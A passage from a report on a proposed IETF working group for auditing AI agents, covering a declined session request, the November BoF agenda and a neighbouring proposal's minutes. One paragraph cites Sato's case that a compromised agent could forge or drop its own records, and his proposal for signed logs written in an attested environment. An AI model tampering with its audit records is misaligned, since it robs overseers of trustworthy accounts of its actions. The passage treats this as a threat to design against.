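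- Sato (2026), in *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, supported the idea and argued that a compromised agent must not be able to forge or drop its own records. He proposed that a separate program in an attested environment should write and sign them. He is promoting drafts of his own that work this way.

The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July, and its public history doesn't include a reason. One reason may have been overlap with a session at the Vienna meeting on forming a group for agent communication protocols.

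AUDIT got its session at the next IETF meeting, held in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November. The 90-minute agenda excluded presentations of particular solutions. Kühlewind was to explain the difference between logging and auditing, and to discuss privacy. Three other speakers had five minutes each for examples from consumer services, company cloud systems, and recorded speech and text. The longest item, at 30 minutes, was an open discussion of the group's scope.

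The session was due to end with questions to the attendees, but it isn't clear how they answered or whether the IETF will form the group. Even strong support wouldn't have settled the matter that day. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), from the July session on the neighbouring proposal, describe that session's show of hands as not binding until the mailing list confirms the result.
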